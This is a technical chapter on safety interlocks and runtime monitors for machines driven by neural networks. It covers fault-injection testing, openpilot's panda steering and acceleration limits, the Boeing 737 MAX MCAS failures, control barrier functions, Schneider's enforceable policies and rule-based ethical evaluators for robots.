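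Sudhakar (2026), in *Amygdalic Decision Architecture for Embedded AI Systems*, proposes using an FPGA to limit a model to a fixed set of actions. Small neural networks classify a camera image and send their answers to the FPGA as short codes. The FPGA looks up the codes in a table and activates one of several actions wired in at the factory, so the networks cannot cause any other action even if they fail. On a production line, the actions might be pass, reject, call a person and halt. If a combination of codes is not in the table, the FPGA defaults to a safe option.

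This guarantee assumes that the FPGA's logic works correctly, the connection delivers the codes without errors, and the circuits that drive the actuators respond correctly. Sudhakar leaves analysis of failures in these parts to future work, and the design has no prototype. The design also does not guarantee the right choice from the menu. One proposed use is a medical device that can administer drug A or drug B, and the model could still select the wrong drug if it misreads an image.

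Sudhakar argues that software limits are inadequate because they share an execution environment with the model. That is a good objection to checks in the same program, but it doesn't apply to a microcontroller with its own memory and power supply. A fixed menu of commands also suits a sorting machine much better than a humanoid. A humanoid with 29 joints and only ten options for each would have 10²⁹ combinations. For most robots, a microcontroller that caps continuous commands is more practical.

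### Testing with injected faults

An interlock may not act for months, so engineers have to cause faults on purpose to find out whether it works. UniLab's three tests, with a NaN, an out-of-range target and a cut feed, are a good start. Each can become a series with exact expected results. For the program at the start of this section, the tests could go as follows:

1. Send 0.30 steadily, then one NaN, then 0.30 again. The motor should receive 0.30 throughout. Repeat with both infinities, and with the bad value in each position of the command. Five bad messages in a row should cause a trip.
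2. Raise the output slowly to 1.05. The motor should level off at 1. Then send 2.1, which should count as a miss.
3. Cut the feed and measure the time until the motor enters its safe state. It should be about 50 milliseconds. Repeat with the cable connected but the model frozen, and again with a program that keeps resending the last message.

The cut-feed test is most informative when run at the worst moment, such as when an arm is moving at full speed with its heaviest load. The arm may drop the load even if the interlock trips on time, so it is sensible to start with a dummy load and nobody nearby.

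The reset needs testing as well. A reset request should fail while the fault is still present, and the first command after a successful reset should not make the machine jump. Another test is to stop the interlock's own program, after which the watchdog in the motor driver should put the motors into their safe state.

The tests should include as much of the real equipment as possible. Ariane 5's developers simulated many complete flights, but replaced the inertial units with software models. They had planned to include the real units but changed their minds in 1992, partly because the units had already passed their own tests, which had never used Ariane 5's trajectory. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the actual flight data, and it failed in the same way.

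## openpilot: fixed limits around a driving network

openpilot is driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. It keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. A neural network plans the driving, and a separate chip runs fixed checks on the resulting commands. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, give its reach as more than 300 car models, 10,000 users and 100 million miles. The code is public, so anyone can read the limits.

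### From the camera to the car

The network runs on a small car-mounted computer with cameras. It processes the video 20 times a second and predicts where the car should go. Ordinary control code turns the prediction into steering and acceleration commands, and on many cars sends 100 steering commands a second. The commands go to the panda, a microcontroller that connects openpilot to the CAN bus, the wiring over which the car's own computers exchange messages.

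According to comma.ai's *Welcome to panda*, the panda's safety code comes from opendbc, the company's software for communicating with cars. The project's documentation, *opendbc*, states that the panda starts in a silent mode and sends nothing until a program selects a safety mode. Released versions disable some of the more permissive modes, including one that allows all output.

Within a safety mode, the variable `controls_allowed` determines whether openpilot's driving commands can pass. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an undated comma.ai post from an earlier generation of the company's hardware, explains the rules. Turning on cruise control sets the variable, and canceling it clears the variable. Pressing the brake must always clear the variable immediately. Pressing the gas pedal used to clear it too, unless a developer changed a flag, but by the release of *openpilot 0.9.9*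 in 2025, whether it did so was an ordinary setting. The network cannot set the variable, because the panda reads the pedal and cruise control signals from the car's own messages.

### Limits for a Hyundai Sonata

Each car has its own limits. The table uses values for the 2020–23 Hyundai Sonata, from a version of the code in comma.ai's online documentation. Torque is in the car's own units.

| Limit | Value | Consequence |
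|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | 384 units in either direction | |
| Rise in torque | 3 units per command | Zero to full torque takes 1.28 seconds |
| Fall in torque | 7 units per command | Full torque to zero takes 0.55 seconds |
| Driver's opposing torque | Ignored up to 50 units, then reduces the cap | The cap reaches zero at 242 units |
| Acceleration | 2 m/s² | The car gains at most 5 meters per second in 2.5 seconds |
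| Braking | 3.5 m/s² | Stopping from 30 meters per second takes at least 129 meters |

The torque cap is based on the manufacturer's judgment. According to a comment in the code, developers should find the largest value the car's original lane-keeping system will request. Some Hyundai, Kia and Genesis models have much stronger steering, so their cap is 270.

The rate limit is asymmetric, like the one described earlier, and a full reversal takes about 1.8 seconds.

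The allowance for the driver's own torque lets a person overpower the system without touching a pedal. If the driver turns the wheel against openpilot with more than 50 units, the cap in openpilot's direction becomes

384 − 2 × (driver's torque − 50)

with a minimum of zero. At 100 units from the driver, openpilot may apply at most 284. At 242, it may apply nothing. The limit on falling torque still applies, so the motor can take half a second to give way completely.

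Toyotas have a different check, which lets the commanded torque exceed the torque that the steering motor is producing by at most 350 units, out of a maximum of 1,500. The commanded torque may fall by at most 25 units per command, partly to avoid nuisance faults. According to a comment in the code, a RAV4 reports a fault if this value reaches 45.

According to *openpilot Safety*, an older description of the system, both the main software and the panda enforce the torque cap and rate limit on Toyotas. The main software clamps an excessive value, whereas the panda blocks the message. As long as the main software works, the panda has nothing to block, so a blocked message is a sign of a fault.

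comma.ai uses only the messages that manufacturers designed for driver assistance, and the car's own steering unit also limits what those messages can do. On a Toyota, for example, it does not respond to torque requests beyond 1,500 units.

A limit on torque or steering angle does not directly limit how sharply the car swerves. Sideways acceleration is the speed squared divided by the turn's radius, so the same steering angle produces roughly four times the acceleration at twice the speed. For Teslas, which accept steering angles instead of torques, comma.ai redesigned the check in version 0.9.9 to keep the maximum sideways acceleration and jerk the same at all speeds. It planned to do the same for certain Toyotas, Fords and Nissans. Such a check depends on an accurate speed, so on Fords the safety code compares two speed readings, which may differ by no more than 2 meters per second.

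### One meter in 0.9 seconds

comma.ai's current *Safety* page sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to take back control immediately, by pressing the brake or the cancel button. The car must also never change course too quickly for the driver to react safely. For this second requirement, comma.ai follows two ISO standards for driver assistance, which it translates into a single figure: at maximum actuation, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move 1 meter sideways.

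If the sideways acceleration is constant, the distance is half the acceleration times the time squared. The acceleration is therefore

2 × 1 / 0.9² ≈ 2.5 m/s²

or about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. Chen and colleagues assume that an average driver takes 2.5 seconds to react. In that time the car would move

½ × 2.47 × 2.5² ≈ 7.7 meters

sideways, or about two American highway lanes. It would also be moving sideways at 6 meters per second, and the driver would still have to stop that motion.

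This simple sum ignores the rate limit. Suppose the Sonata's full torque produces the same 2.5 m/s², and the acceleration builds up with the torque over 1.28 seconds. The car then moves much less before the driver reacts:

| Driver reacts after | Constant acceleration | Acceleration builds up over 1.28 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 second | 1.2 meters | 0.3 meters |
| 1.5 seconds | 2.8 meters | 1.1 meters |
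| 2.0 seconds | 4.9 meters | 2.5 meters |
| 2.5 seconds | 7.7 meters | 4.4 meters |

A car 1.9 meters wide, centered in a 3.7-meter lane, has 0.9 meters on each side. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car will be partly in the next lane even with the slower build-up.

The sum leaves out some things that help the driver. The steering takes time to respond, and a person holding the wheel feels it turn and may resist before consciously reacting. That resistance also lowers the torque cap. But neither column includes the distance the car travels while the driver steers back. The limit gives an alert driver with hands on the wheel a reasonable chance to correct a sudden swerve, but a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react may be too late.

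### Tests of the safety code

comma.ai writes the safety code in C and holds it to MISRA C:2012, a set of rules that forbid error-prone uses of the language. The program cppcheck searches the code for violations. The compiler treats its warnings as errors, so code that triggers one does not build. Each supported car variant has its own tests of the limits, and together these tests must run every line of the safety code. comma.ai also tests the panda's hardware, including how long messages take to pass through it, and tests openpilot in cars before each release.

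comma.ai uses mutation testing to check the search for rule violations. In a mutation test, a script deliberately inserts an error and confirms that the checks catch it. This guards against a checker that has stopped working and reports no violations for that reason.

The mutation test described in *opendbc* covers the coding rules but not the driving limits. Running every line of code doesn't show that the tests would catch a wrong limit. A test that sends torques of 100 and 1,000 exercises both outcomes of the Sonata's torque check, but it would still pass if someone changed the cap from 384 to 500. The tests for each car may well catch such a change, and a mutation test of the limits would check this by changing the 384 and requiring at least one test to fail.

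Because openpilot is open source, anyone can change the limits. comma.ai requires modified versions to keep and pass the full set of safety tests. It bans violators from its servers, but their software can still drive a car.

### Independence from the driving network

In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai claims that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network" or on anything else on the main computer. It invites developers to experiment with the model as long as they leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone. comma.ai's own *openpilot 0.11* introduced a driving model trained entirely inside a simulator that is itself a neural network. Such a change does not require a new torque cap, because the cap depends on the car.

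The claim is sound if "functional safety" means protection against malfunctions, as it usually does in the car industry. The panda still enforces the limits if the network outputs nonsense. Harm from a working system that misjudges the road falls under a different standard, ISO 21448, and the panda's limits only make that harm develop more slowly.

The panda's limits depend partly on the main computer, where software identifies the car and selects the panda's safety mode. If that software mistook one of the Hyundai models with stronger steering for an ordinary one, the panda could apply a cap of 384 where 270 was appropriate.

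openpilot's safety also requires an attentive driver. Its monitor uses a camera to detect distraction, and it runs on the main computer with a neural network of its own. The overall safety of the car therefore does depend on a network, though not the one that drives. comma.ai acknowledges in *Safety* that an alert driver is "necessary, but not sufficient".

The other condition is that doing nothing must be safe. comma.ai says it always is in a Level 2 system, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise throughout. Safety depends on this condition whenever the panda blocks a command, because the driver is the only backup.

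On a bend, failing to steer can be as dangerous as swerving. A car traveling at 30 meters per second around a curve with a radius of 500 meters needs a sideways acceleration of 30²/500, or 1.8 m/s², to stay in its lane. If the steering assistance stops and the wheel returns to center, the car drifts 0.9 meters off its path in the first second and 5.6 meters in 2.5 seconds. Whether it is safe for the assistance to stop therefore also depends on the driver's attention.

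comma.ai's *Limitations* is frank about how much this demands. It warns that unexpected steering may occur, that the system may not steer around pedestrians or stopped vehicles, and that the driver must be ready to correct it at all times.

### Simulated perception faults

Chen and colleagues connected openpilot 0.9.7 to a driving simulator to test what happens when the network's outputs are wrong. They altered the outputs to mimic errors that misleading images on a road or vehicle can cause. The altered outputs gave the wrong distance to the car ahead, the wrong steering, or both. Each of these three kinds of fault had 120 runs, spread over six traffic situations. Without any safeguards, every run ended in an accident.

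The simulator did not include the panda, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own version of its range check. They give the same acceleration and braking limits as the Sonata table. They also simulated automatic emergency braking and a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds. The table shows the share of accidents that each combination prevented.

| Safeguards | Distance fault | Steering fault | Both faults |
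|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and range check | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Automatic braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Automatic braking using the faulty distance | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Driver, range check and automatic braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

Chen and colleagues never ran the range check alone, so its effect can only be estimated by comparing the first two rows. For distance faults, the share of accidents prevented was 5 points higher with the check, but with 120 runs in each group the margin of error is about 12 points, so the difference could be chance. The published figures for the driver alone also add up to only 92 percent, which suggests a misprint in that row. For steering faults, the check made almost no difference.

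This is expected of a check on the size of commands, because a car that misjudges the distance to another may approach it too fast without ever exceeding 2 m/s² of acceleration. Chen and colleagues describe one failure in which openpilot stopped detecting the car ahead when it was about 2 meters away and accelerated into it.

With both faults together, adding the range check cut the share of accidents prevented from 69 to 38 percent, far more than chance would explain. Nearly all the additional accidents were lane departures. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results of combined safeguards to automatic braking overriding the driver's steering, but the drop also appears without automatic braking. It may come from how the simulation combined the driver with the check. In a real car, the driver's steering and braking do not pass through the panda, so the panda cannot block them.

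Automatic braking shows the value of independent sensors much more clearly. It prevented every accident caused by distance faults when it had its own distance sensor, but only about a fifth of them when it used the network's faulty distance estimate. It also prevented some lane departures by stopping the car before it left the lane.

Chen and colleagues also tried a trained model as a safeguard. It tracked how much its commands differed from openpilot's, using a running score like CUSUM's, and took over when the score was high enough. The model received correct sensor data. For distance faults, it almost eliminated collisions with the car ahead, but the car running openpilot left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 66 percent of runs. Depending on the fault, the model prevented 23 to 40 percent of accidents.

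The driver's reaction time mattered most for steering faults. A simulated driver who reacted in 1 second prevented 78 percent of those accidents, compared with 48 percent at 2.5 seconds and 40 percent at 3.5. These figures support comma.ai's insistence on an attentive driver, but more than a fifth of the accidents still happened with the fastest driver. The simulated driver also followed fixed rules, and real drivers are less predictable.

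The experiment provides little evidence about the panda's steering limits, because Chen and colleagues do not report testing the torque cap, the rate limit or the allowance for the driver's torque. The network has also changed since version 0.9.7, so newer versions may respond differently to the same faults.

### Steering modes that an outside limiter cannot make safe

comma.ai warns developers not to bypass the steering unit's own limits. Many cars have a self-parking mode that can turn the wheel with great force at very low speed. Some hobbyists have used this mode to steer at higher speeds, where the same force could throw the car off the road or roll it over before the driver could react. When comma.ai tried it in a Prius on a closed airstrip, the author of the warning expected the car to flip.

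According to comma.ai, no safety code outside the steering unit can make this mode safe at highway speed, even on a microcontroller with the highest automotive safety rating, which the panda does not have. An outside limiter would have to rely on the car's steering-angle sensor, which can glitch or fail and which the manufacturer did not design for safety-critical use. The steering unit can limit the rate without that sensor because it can calculate how fast the wheel is turning from how it drives the motor.

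## What the checks guarantee and what a bounded command can still do

openpilot's limits hold whatever its network outputs, yet a car that obeys all of them can still leave its lane. Any interlock that only checks commands has this gap. It gives a firm guarantee about the numbers that reach the motors, but a much weaker one about where the machine ends up.

### The guarantee and its proof

When the short program that combined all the checks runs the example actuator, its guarantee is:

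*While the interlock runs correctly and is the only path to the actuators, every command it sends is finite, lies between −1 and +1, and differs from the command before it by at most 0.02, whatever the model does.*

The proof is by induction: the first command obeys the limits, and if any command obeys them, so does the next. The program starts with `last` at 0, which is finite and in range. Now suppose that the last command was finite and in range. In the next control period, the program does one of three things:

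- It counts a miss and sends the last command again. That command is finite and in range, and the change is 0.
- It accepts the model's message. The message has passed the finiteness test, so the clamp produces a finite target between −1 and +1. The program then moves from the last command toward the target by at most 0.02, without overshooting. The new command lies between two values that are both in range, so it is in range too.
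- It trips. The safe-state response then takes over, and an engineer has to check that response separately.

With several motors, the same argument applies to each one. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so it holds for a network of any size, after retraining and during an attack. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can make a step larger by about 0.00000003, so an automated test of the rate limit should allow for this.

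The proof does depend on several assumptions about everything around the model:

- The processor runs the program as written. On the VOXL 2 drone, the compiler changed what a correct clamp did with NaN.
- No other program can command the motors, and the model cannot change the limits or the stored value `last`.
- The loop runs every 10 milliseconds. The proof limits the change per control period, and only a steady loop turns that into a limit per second.
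- The starting value of `last` matches what the motor is doing. Otherwise the first command can make the machine jump.
- The limits stay fixed, since a sudden drop in the cap can force a choice between the cap and the rate limit.

The safe state may need an exemption from the rate limit. If the last command was 0.8 and the safe state is "motors off", switching off at once is a change of 0.8, or 40 times the limit. A ramp would obey the limit but take 0.4 seconds. With an exemption, the limit holds for every command up to the trip, which then makes one larger change to a value the engineer chose in advance. A faulty model can still cause that change by sending five bad messages in a row. The machine therefore has to withstand both that change and a stop by the motor driver's watchdog, from any command in range.

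### A cart and a wall

Suppose the example actuator drives a cart, and its commands are accelerations in meters per second squared. The cap is then 1 m/s² and the rate limit is 2 m/s³. The cart stands 10 meters from a wall, and the model outputs a constant 0.5.

Every check passes. The command is finite and only half the cap. It stays constant, so the rate limiter has nothing to do and the shift detector's differences are all zero. The messages are fresh, and the cart is making progress, so neither the watchdog nor the stall check trips. After t seconds, the cart has covered 0.25t² meters. It hits the wall after √40, or 6.3 seconds, at 3.2 meters per second. (These figures leave out the first quarter of a second, in which the rate limiter brings the command up from 0 to 0.5.)

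| Time | Distance covered | Speed | Room left | Needed to stop, braking at once | Needed to stop, with the rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 9.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.1 m |
| 4.0 s | 4.0 m | 2.0 m/s | 6.0 m | 2.0 m | 3.1 m |
| 4.8 s | 5.8 m | 2.4 m/s | 4.2 m | 2.9 m | 4.2 m |
| 5.2 s | 6.7 m | 2.6 m/s | 3.3 m | 3.3 m | 4.8 m |
| 6.0 s | 9.0 m | 3.0 m/s | 1.0 m | 4.5 m | 6.2 m |

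At full braking, a cart moving at speed v needs v²/2 meters to stop. With this constant acceleration, that is always half the distance it has already covered. Once the cart has covered 6.7 meters, it needs all of the remaining 3.3 meters to stop. After that, even instant full braking is too late to prevent the crash, which is still more than a second away.

At the rate limit of 2 m/s³, changing the commanded acceleration from +0.5 to −1 m/s² takes 0.75 seconds, so the last chance to brake comes almost a meter earlier, at 5.8 meters.

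Tightening the cap to 0.5 would make things worse here. It would still let the 0.5 command through, but it would halve the braking, and the last chance to stop would come at 5 meters.

The cap limits how quickly a dangerous situation can develop. Starting from rest, the cart can reach at most 1 meter per second in one second, or 10 meters per second in ten. openpilot's limits similarly give the driver time to react.

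How much a cap protects depends on what the command controls. If the model commands the cart's speed, a cap limits the speed, but the cart can still reach the wall if it keeps moving. If the model commands a target position, a cap at 9 meters keeps the cart off the wall, provided the motor's controller doesn't overshoot. A fixed position limit doesn't protect a person who walks in front of the cart.

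### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, had limits that applied to each action separately, but the effects of its actions added up. MCAS was ordinary code with no learned model. If the angle of attack was too high, it pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

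The original MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second and by at most 2.5 degrees per activation, according to FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's account of the redesign. It therefore had both a rate limit and a cap, but the cap limited each movement, not the stabilizer's position. MCAS reset whenever a pilot used the electric trim switches, which move the same stabilizer. If the angle of attack still seemed too high five seconds later, MCAS activated again and could move the stabilizer by up to another 2.5 degrees.

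On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS, an automatic system that could push the plane's nose down, used only one sensor. According to the US accident investigators' report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019), MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

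KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from the Indonesian investigators, lists these movements one by one. The cockpit scale for the stabilizer runs from 0, which is fully nose down, to about 17, and one unit is one degree. For more than five minutes, the pilots countered each push, and the recorded settings stayed between 4.5 and 6.3. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were mostly shorter. This is what followed, starting from a setting of 5.4:

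| Seconds | Movement | Setting afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic, nose down for 8 seconds | 3.4 |
| 8 | First officer, nose up for 1 second | 3.5 |
| 15 | Automatic, nose down for 3 seconds | 2.9 |
| 17 | First officer, nose up for 1 second, then 4 more | 3.4 |
| 27 | Automatic, nose down for 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 36 | First officer, nose up for 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 43 | Automatic, nose down for 4 seconds | 0.3 |

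The largest single movement was 2.1 degrees over 8 seconds, which is within both limits. Together, the movements moved the stabilizer 5.1 degrees, almost to the end of its travel, in less than 50 seconds. The first officer was pulling on the control column with up to 93 pounds of force. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, a faulty sensor reading also activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

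JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents an international panel's examination of the aircraft's certification. A passage quoted in Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) reports Boeing's conclusion that several mistaken activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to its trimmed state after each. If crews always did that, every activation would start from the same state, and a limit on each one would also limit the total. The design's safety therefore depended on what the pilots did between activations.

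Boeing's tests made the pilots' task look easier than it was. The NTSB found that the simulator sessions reproduced the stabilizer's movement but not the other effects of a faulty sensor, such as a vibrating control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. A different crew, on the same aircraft's previous flight, did manage to stop the movements by cutting power to the trim motor.

The redesigned MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and the pilots' trim switches no longer reset it. It also measures how far the stabilizer has moved from a reference position, which is where it was when MCAS first activated. If that distance reaches a limit, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight, while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone. According to the FAA, the reference position resets after one minute on autopilot or five minutes of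 manual flight at a normal angle of attack. Any limit that resets needs a test with a fault that returns after every reset.

Many robot models output changes in position, and a limit on each change has the same weakness as the original MCAS. If an arm may move 1 centimeter per command and receives 100 commands a second, it can move a meter in one second without breaking the limit.

### States from which the machine can still be saved

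A limit on the total would not be enough for the cart, because how fast it can safely go depends on how much room it has left. If d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed toward it, the cart can still stop as long as

v²/2 ≤ d

The cart's safe set consists of all combinations of distance and speed that satisfy this condition. In general, a safe set contains every state from which some sequence of allowed commands avoids failure forever. The recoverable region in the Simplex architecture is the part of this set from which one particular backup controller can prevent failure.

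Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, describe the standard way to calculate a safe set. For each state, find the best possible attempt to avoid failure and record how close to failure the machine comes during that attempt. The result is the state's value:

value = the largest achievable minimum distance from failure

The safe set consists of the states whose value is zero or more. For the cart, the best attempt is full braking, so the value is d − v²/2. This value is 4 meters after four seconds and reaches zero after 5.2 seconds.

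A safety filter uses this value to keep the machine inside the set. The simplest version uses the same switching rule as Simplex, with full braking as the cart's backup. This filter overrides the model as little as possible, but it lets the cart speed toward the wall until the last moment and then brakes fully.

A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. It is a number h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows h to shrink only in proportion to its size:

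rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant that the engineer chooses. For the cart, h can be the value d − v²/2. While the cart moves toward the wall with acceleration a, d falls at the rate v, and v²/2 grows at the rate v × a. So h changes at the rate −v(1 + a), and the condition becomes

a ≤ αh/v − 1

With α at 1 per second, the highest acceleration allowed after two seconds is 7.5 m/s², far above the cap, so the filter does nothing. After four seconds, the limit is 1 m/s². It falls to 0.5 m/s² once the cart has covered about 4.5 meters, and the filter then begins to reduce the model's command. At the edge of the safe set, where h is zero, the limit is −1 m/s², or full braking. The cart slows down well before the wall, then creeps toward it without touching it. A larger α would make the filter intervene later and more abruptly.

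If a command has several components, the filter typically looks for the allowed command closest to the model's. A filter of this kind eliminated joint and collision violations on the simulated H1 humanoid, but the robot still fell over, because a filter protects only against the failures its designers specified.

For most machines, nobody can write down the safe set as a short formula. Reachability analysis computes it instead. One method marks the failure states, then repeatedly marks every state from which all commands lead to a marked state, until there are no new states to mark. The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of variables. With 100 grid values for each variable, the cart needs 10,000 grid points. An arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, so it needs 10²⁴ points.

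Another form of the analysis works forward from the machine's current state to find where it could go. Nesti and colleagues warn that this may take too much memory and processing for a real-time system. They suggest fixed limits on speed and on the distance to nearby obstacles if the equations of motion are hard to write, and they used such limits on their rover.

Pandya and colleagues approximate the value with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and use it to filter the outputs of language models in simulated driving and online shopping. In shopping, failure might mean a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living. Approximating the value this way avoids the huge grid, but it makes the filter a trained model, which can be wrong in situations its training didn't cover.

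### What a safety filter needs

The proof about commands uses only numbers the interlock already has. A filter also needs a correct model of how the machine responds to commands and trustworthy measurements of the machine's state.

Suppose the filter switches to full braking at the last moment, calculated for a deceleration of 1 m/s², but a wet floor reduces the deceleration to 0.8 m/s². The cart then hits the wall at about 1.2 meters per second. If the brakes work perfectly but the distance sensor reads half a meter too high, the cart brakes too late and hits the wall at 1 meter per second. An engineer can allow for both errors by assuming the weaker brakes and subtracting half a meter from every reading. Braking then starts after 5.8 meters instead of 6.7, which costs some performance, and the margins protect the cart only from errors up to the assumed size.

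Robots that rely on cameras often get their measurements from trained models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that sensor noise and perception errors carry over into the description of the scene that later checks use. Even a filter with perfect equations can therefore depend on a neural network's estimate of where the wall is.

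Deliberately false measurements are harder to allow for than noise. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves how much redundancy monitors for mobile phone networks need. Without noise, a monitor can withstand an attacker who controls q measurements only if it could still determine the safety-relevant part of the state after losing any 2q measurements. For example, if three sensors measure the same distance and one reading is false, the monitor can identify it because the other two agree. With only two sensors, it can detect a disagreement but can't determine which reading is correct.

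The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. This works because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The cart has no such option near the wall, so its filter would have to use the lower of the two distance readings.

A filter can run first and a simple interlock last, so that the command limits still hold if the filter's equations are wrong. But the filter has to account for those limits. A filter designed for instant full braking will start braking too late if a rate limiter spreads the change over 0.75 seconds. The filter's state therefore has to include the last command sent, along with distance and speed.

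### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any monitor of this kind, even one with perfect measurements. The computer scientist Fred Schneider proved this for computer security in 2000. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers a monitor that observes a program's steps as it runs and stops the program if the next step would break a rule. The monitor knows what has happened so far, but not what the program will do later or might have done instead. It can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

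1. Each run obeys or breaks the rule on its own. "The robot succeeds in 95 percent of runs" fails this condition, because it describes many runs together.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties, whether or not they concern physical danger. "No command exceeds 1" is an example. If a command of 1.2 is about to go out, the monitor can detect the violation at that moment and block the command.

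"The task eventually gets done" is not a safety property. However long a robot has worked without success, it might still succeed, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Schneider gives a similar example from online shopping. After a customer pays, a monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything except delivering the service, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the program may stop.

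The usual substitute is a timeout. A rule such as "the task is done within 60 seconds" is violated at a definite moment, so an interlock can trip on it. But this rule is stricter than the original, because the interlock also stops a robot that would have finished after 61 seconds. A longer timeout leaves a stuck robot running for longer.

A monitor that can only stop a program cannot make it meet a deadline in seconds, because the clock keeps running after the program stops. An interlock that trips after 60 seconds therefore detects a missed deadline without preventing it. A monitor that can also issue its own commands could bring in a backup controller after 40 seconds, which might finish the job in time. Schneider notes that a monitor that can only stop the program can still enforce a limit counted in program steps, because the steps stop when the program does.

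Momentum creates the same difficulty for the cart. The rule "the cart never hits the wall" meets all three conditions, since a collision happens at a definite moment. But blocking the model's command at that moment is too late to prevent the collision, because the cart keeps moving. The interlock has to enforce a stricter rule, that the cart never leaves its safe set, and act while braking can still keep the cart inside.

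Schneider's result assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. For an interlock, these conditions mean that every motor command passes through it and that the model cannot change its limits.

Schneider also shows that several monitors running together enforce all their rules, so designers can write and test each check separately. This result covers monitors that stop the program, but not checks that change a command and pass it on. The second of two such checks can produce a command that violates the first check's rule, as in the earlier example of a norm cap followed by a rate limit. An interlock that clamps therefore needs a proof for the whole sequence of checks, like the one at the start of this section.

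## How interlocks compare with learned ethical evaluation

Some failures can't be written as conditions on position and speed, because they depend on what a movement means to the people nearby. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of water across a kitchen, stops in front of a child and opens its hand. If the hand holds a hot pan instead, the commanded joint angles and their timing can be identical, so no check on those numbers can distinguish the two cases.

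A learned evaluator can also approve a sensible plan that leads to an invalid command. A good evaluator would approve "Hand the child a cup of water", but if the calculation that turns the plan into joint angles then fails, the command is NaN. An evaluator that receives only the plan can't detect this failure, so its approval offers no protection against it.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla et al., 2026) uses an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a single movement can be described as "moving one's finger", "pulling the trigger" or "committing murder". Moral reasons mostly concern descriptions like "committing murder", whereas a motor receives only the equivalent of "moving one's finger".

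### What an ethical evaluator takes in and puts out

An ethical evaluator is a program that takes a proposed action and returns a judgment of whether it is acceptable. Its input has up to three parts:

- the proposed action, usually in words ("hand the pan to the child") or as a call to one of the robot's skills
- the scene, as camera images or a list of facts
- the instruction that a person gave the robot

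A learned ethical evaluator may output a score, such as a 0.83 probability that the action is unacceptable, which ordinary code then compares with a threshold. It may instead output a verdict to allow the action, block it or ask a person. Some evaluators also give a reason or propose a different action.

Each missing input limits what an evaluator can detect. For example, it can't detect that the pan is hot without the scene, or distinguish a delivery someone ordered from one nobody wanted without the instruction.

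### Rule-based evaluators

The oldest evaluators apply rules that people wrote. In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots. It would sit between the robot's planner and its weapons and block any use of force that violated constraints drawn from the laws of war.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a consequence engine, which simulates each available action before the robot takes one. In the paper's example, a person is walking toward a hole. The engine scores each simulated outcome 0 if the person stays safe, 4 if they collide with the robot and 10 if they fall into the hole. If all actions leave the person equally safe, the robot pursues its ordinary goal. Otherwise it picks an action with the lowest score for the person. A robot that normally avoids bumping into people will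 move into this person's path because a collision scores lower than a fall.

In an earlier experiment, small robots stood in for the people. The robot prevented the fall every time when there was one "person", but with two it rescued at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent.

Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine so that a model checker, a program that explores every possible run, could verify it in a simulated world of 25 squares. They proved that if the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never come to believe that this person has fallen. They could not prove that nobody ever falls, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. The proof covers the robot's beliefs, so it gives no assurance if a sensor fails to detect the person.

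A newer example uses SLEEC rules, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine for a robot that helps diabetes patients in a rehabilitation center. Each rule has a default and a list of exceptions, and the last exception that applies wins. One rule covers a patient who is not exercising:

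1. By default, show the next exercise after one minute.
2. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, encourage them.
3. If the robot has already encouraged them, ask how they want to proceed.
4. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, suspend the session and alert a nurse.

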